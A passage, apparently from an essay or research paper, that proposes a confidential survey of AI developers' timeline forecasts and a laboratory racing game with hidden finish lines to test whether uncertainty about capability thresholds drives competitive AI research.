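| Year | Developer A's chance that it happens this year | A's hazard rate if it has not happened yet | Developer B's chance that it happens this year | B's hazard rate if it has not happened yet |
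|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 3% | 3% | 15% | 19% |
| 3 | 15% | 16% | 10% | 15% |
| 4 | 30% | 38% | 5% | 9% |
| Later or never | 50% | | 50% | |

Both would give four years as their median, but B has more reason to hurry now, while A has more reason to hurry after two quiet years. If effort follows the hazard rate, A speeds up during those two years and B slows down. Researchers who surveyed only medians could not tell A from B or explain why they acted differently.

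The survey would have to specify one milestone, because forecasters' timelines refer to different ones. Mowshowitz distinguishes between an AI that can take over AI research, one that can do all white-collar work, and the point at which people can no longer change course. Respondents should also estimate the probability that the threshold does not exist, separately from the probability that it is far away.

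Asking developers for calendar dates creates another problem, because the dates depend on how fast they plan to go. A developer that has decided to double its research budget will forecast an earlier date for that reason alone, and the survey would seem to show that being close to runaway self-improvement causes racing. The survey can avoid this by asking how many years of progress remain at the 2026 pace. It would also need to ask how far ahead of or behind their rivals respondents think they are.

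Researchers could put these questions twice a year to the people who allocate computing power, keep the answers confidential, and compare them with each developer's research share over the following six months. To isolate the effect of uncertainty, they would match developers whose answers give the same average distance to the threshold and the same doubt about whether it exists, but a different spread of possible distances. If uncertainty leads to pre-emption, the developer with the wider spread should do more research when a rival is close. If it discourages developers instead, those far behind should do less research when their spread is wider. Finding no difference in either group would be evidence against the claim that uncertainty itself affects racing.

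The same answers could distinguish pessimistic learning from a rising hazard rate, because they would show both how likely developers think the next stretch of progress is to cross a threshold and how much they doubt that one exists. Confidentiality matters because a company seeking investors has reason to say publicly that the breakthrough is near.

### A laboratory race with a hidden finish

An experiment could control whether the players know where the finish is and whether it is the same for everyone, the two things that are hardest to separate in real companies. Suppose each player races against a computer that starts ahead and moves one step per round. The player can take one step for free or spend points to take two. The extra step requires 18 points in the first round and 0.1 fewer each round until it reaches 17, which gives players a small reason to wait. The first to finish wins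 100 points, and they split the prize if they finish in the same round.

In the races with a known finish, the computer has 10 steps to go. In the others, each new step has a 10% chance of being the last, so the average is still 10. With a common threshold, both racers are looking for the same finish. With separate draws, each has its own, and starting behind makes no difference. A player who maximised expected winnings would buy extra steps as follows:

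| Type of race | Known finish | Hidden finish |
|---|---|---|
| Common threshold, player starts one step behind | In rounds 8 and 9 | In rounds 1 and 2 |
| Common threshold, player starts four steps behind | In rounds 5 to 9 | Never |
| Separate draws, either starting gap | In round 9 | Never |

Hiding a common threshold makes a player who is one step behind hurry, but makes chasing unprofitable for a player who is four steps behind. When the threshold is known, the player four steps behind spends 87 points to win 100. When it is hidden, chasing would mean spending about 73 points on average to win about 66, because the computer often wins first. If each player's threshold is drawn separately and hidden, an extra step adds only about 4.5 points to expected winnings, so it is never worth the points it takes.

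People are unlikely to follow the table exactly. Players in Kassab and Xie's experiment kept competing after they had fallen too far behind to profit. But differences between conditions would still be informative. If players one step behind a common threshold bought no earlier when it was hidden, that would count against pre-emption under uncertainty. If those four steps behind chased just as often when the threshold was hidden as when it was known, that would count against the idea that uncertainty discourages laggards. If players with separate draws also tried harder after starting behind, they would be reacting to the appearance of losing rather than to their real chances.

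Players in these races learn nothing about their chances from a failed step. Further versions, with two human players who start level, could make failures informative. In one, either every new step in a race would have a 20% chance of winning or none would have any chance, with even odds between the two. The first step would still succeed 10% of the time, but after five failures the chance for the next step would be only about 5%. In another, the threshold for winning would be the same for both players and equally likely to lie at any step from 1 to 19. The average would again be 10, but the chance for the next step would rise from about 5% at the start to 10% after nine failures and to certainty at the last step. If players slowed down in the first version and sped up in the second, they would be following the odds. If they slowed down in both, repeated failure would be discouraging them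 even when it should make them more hopeful.
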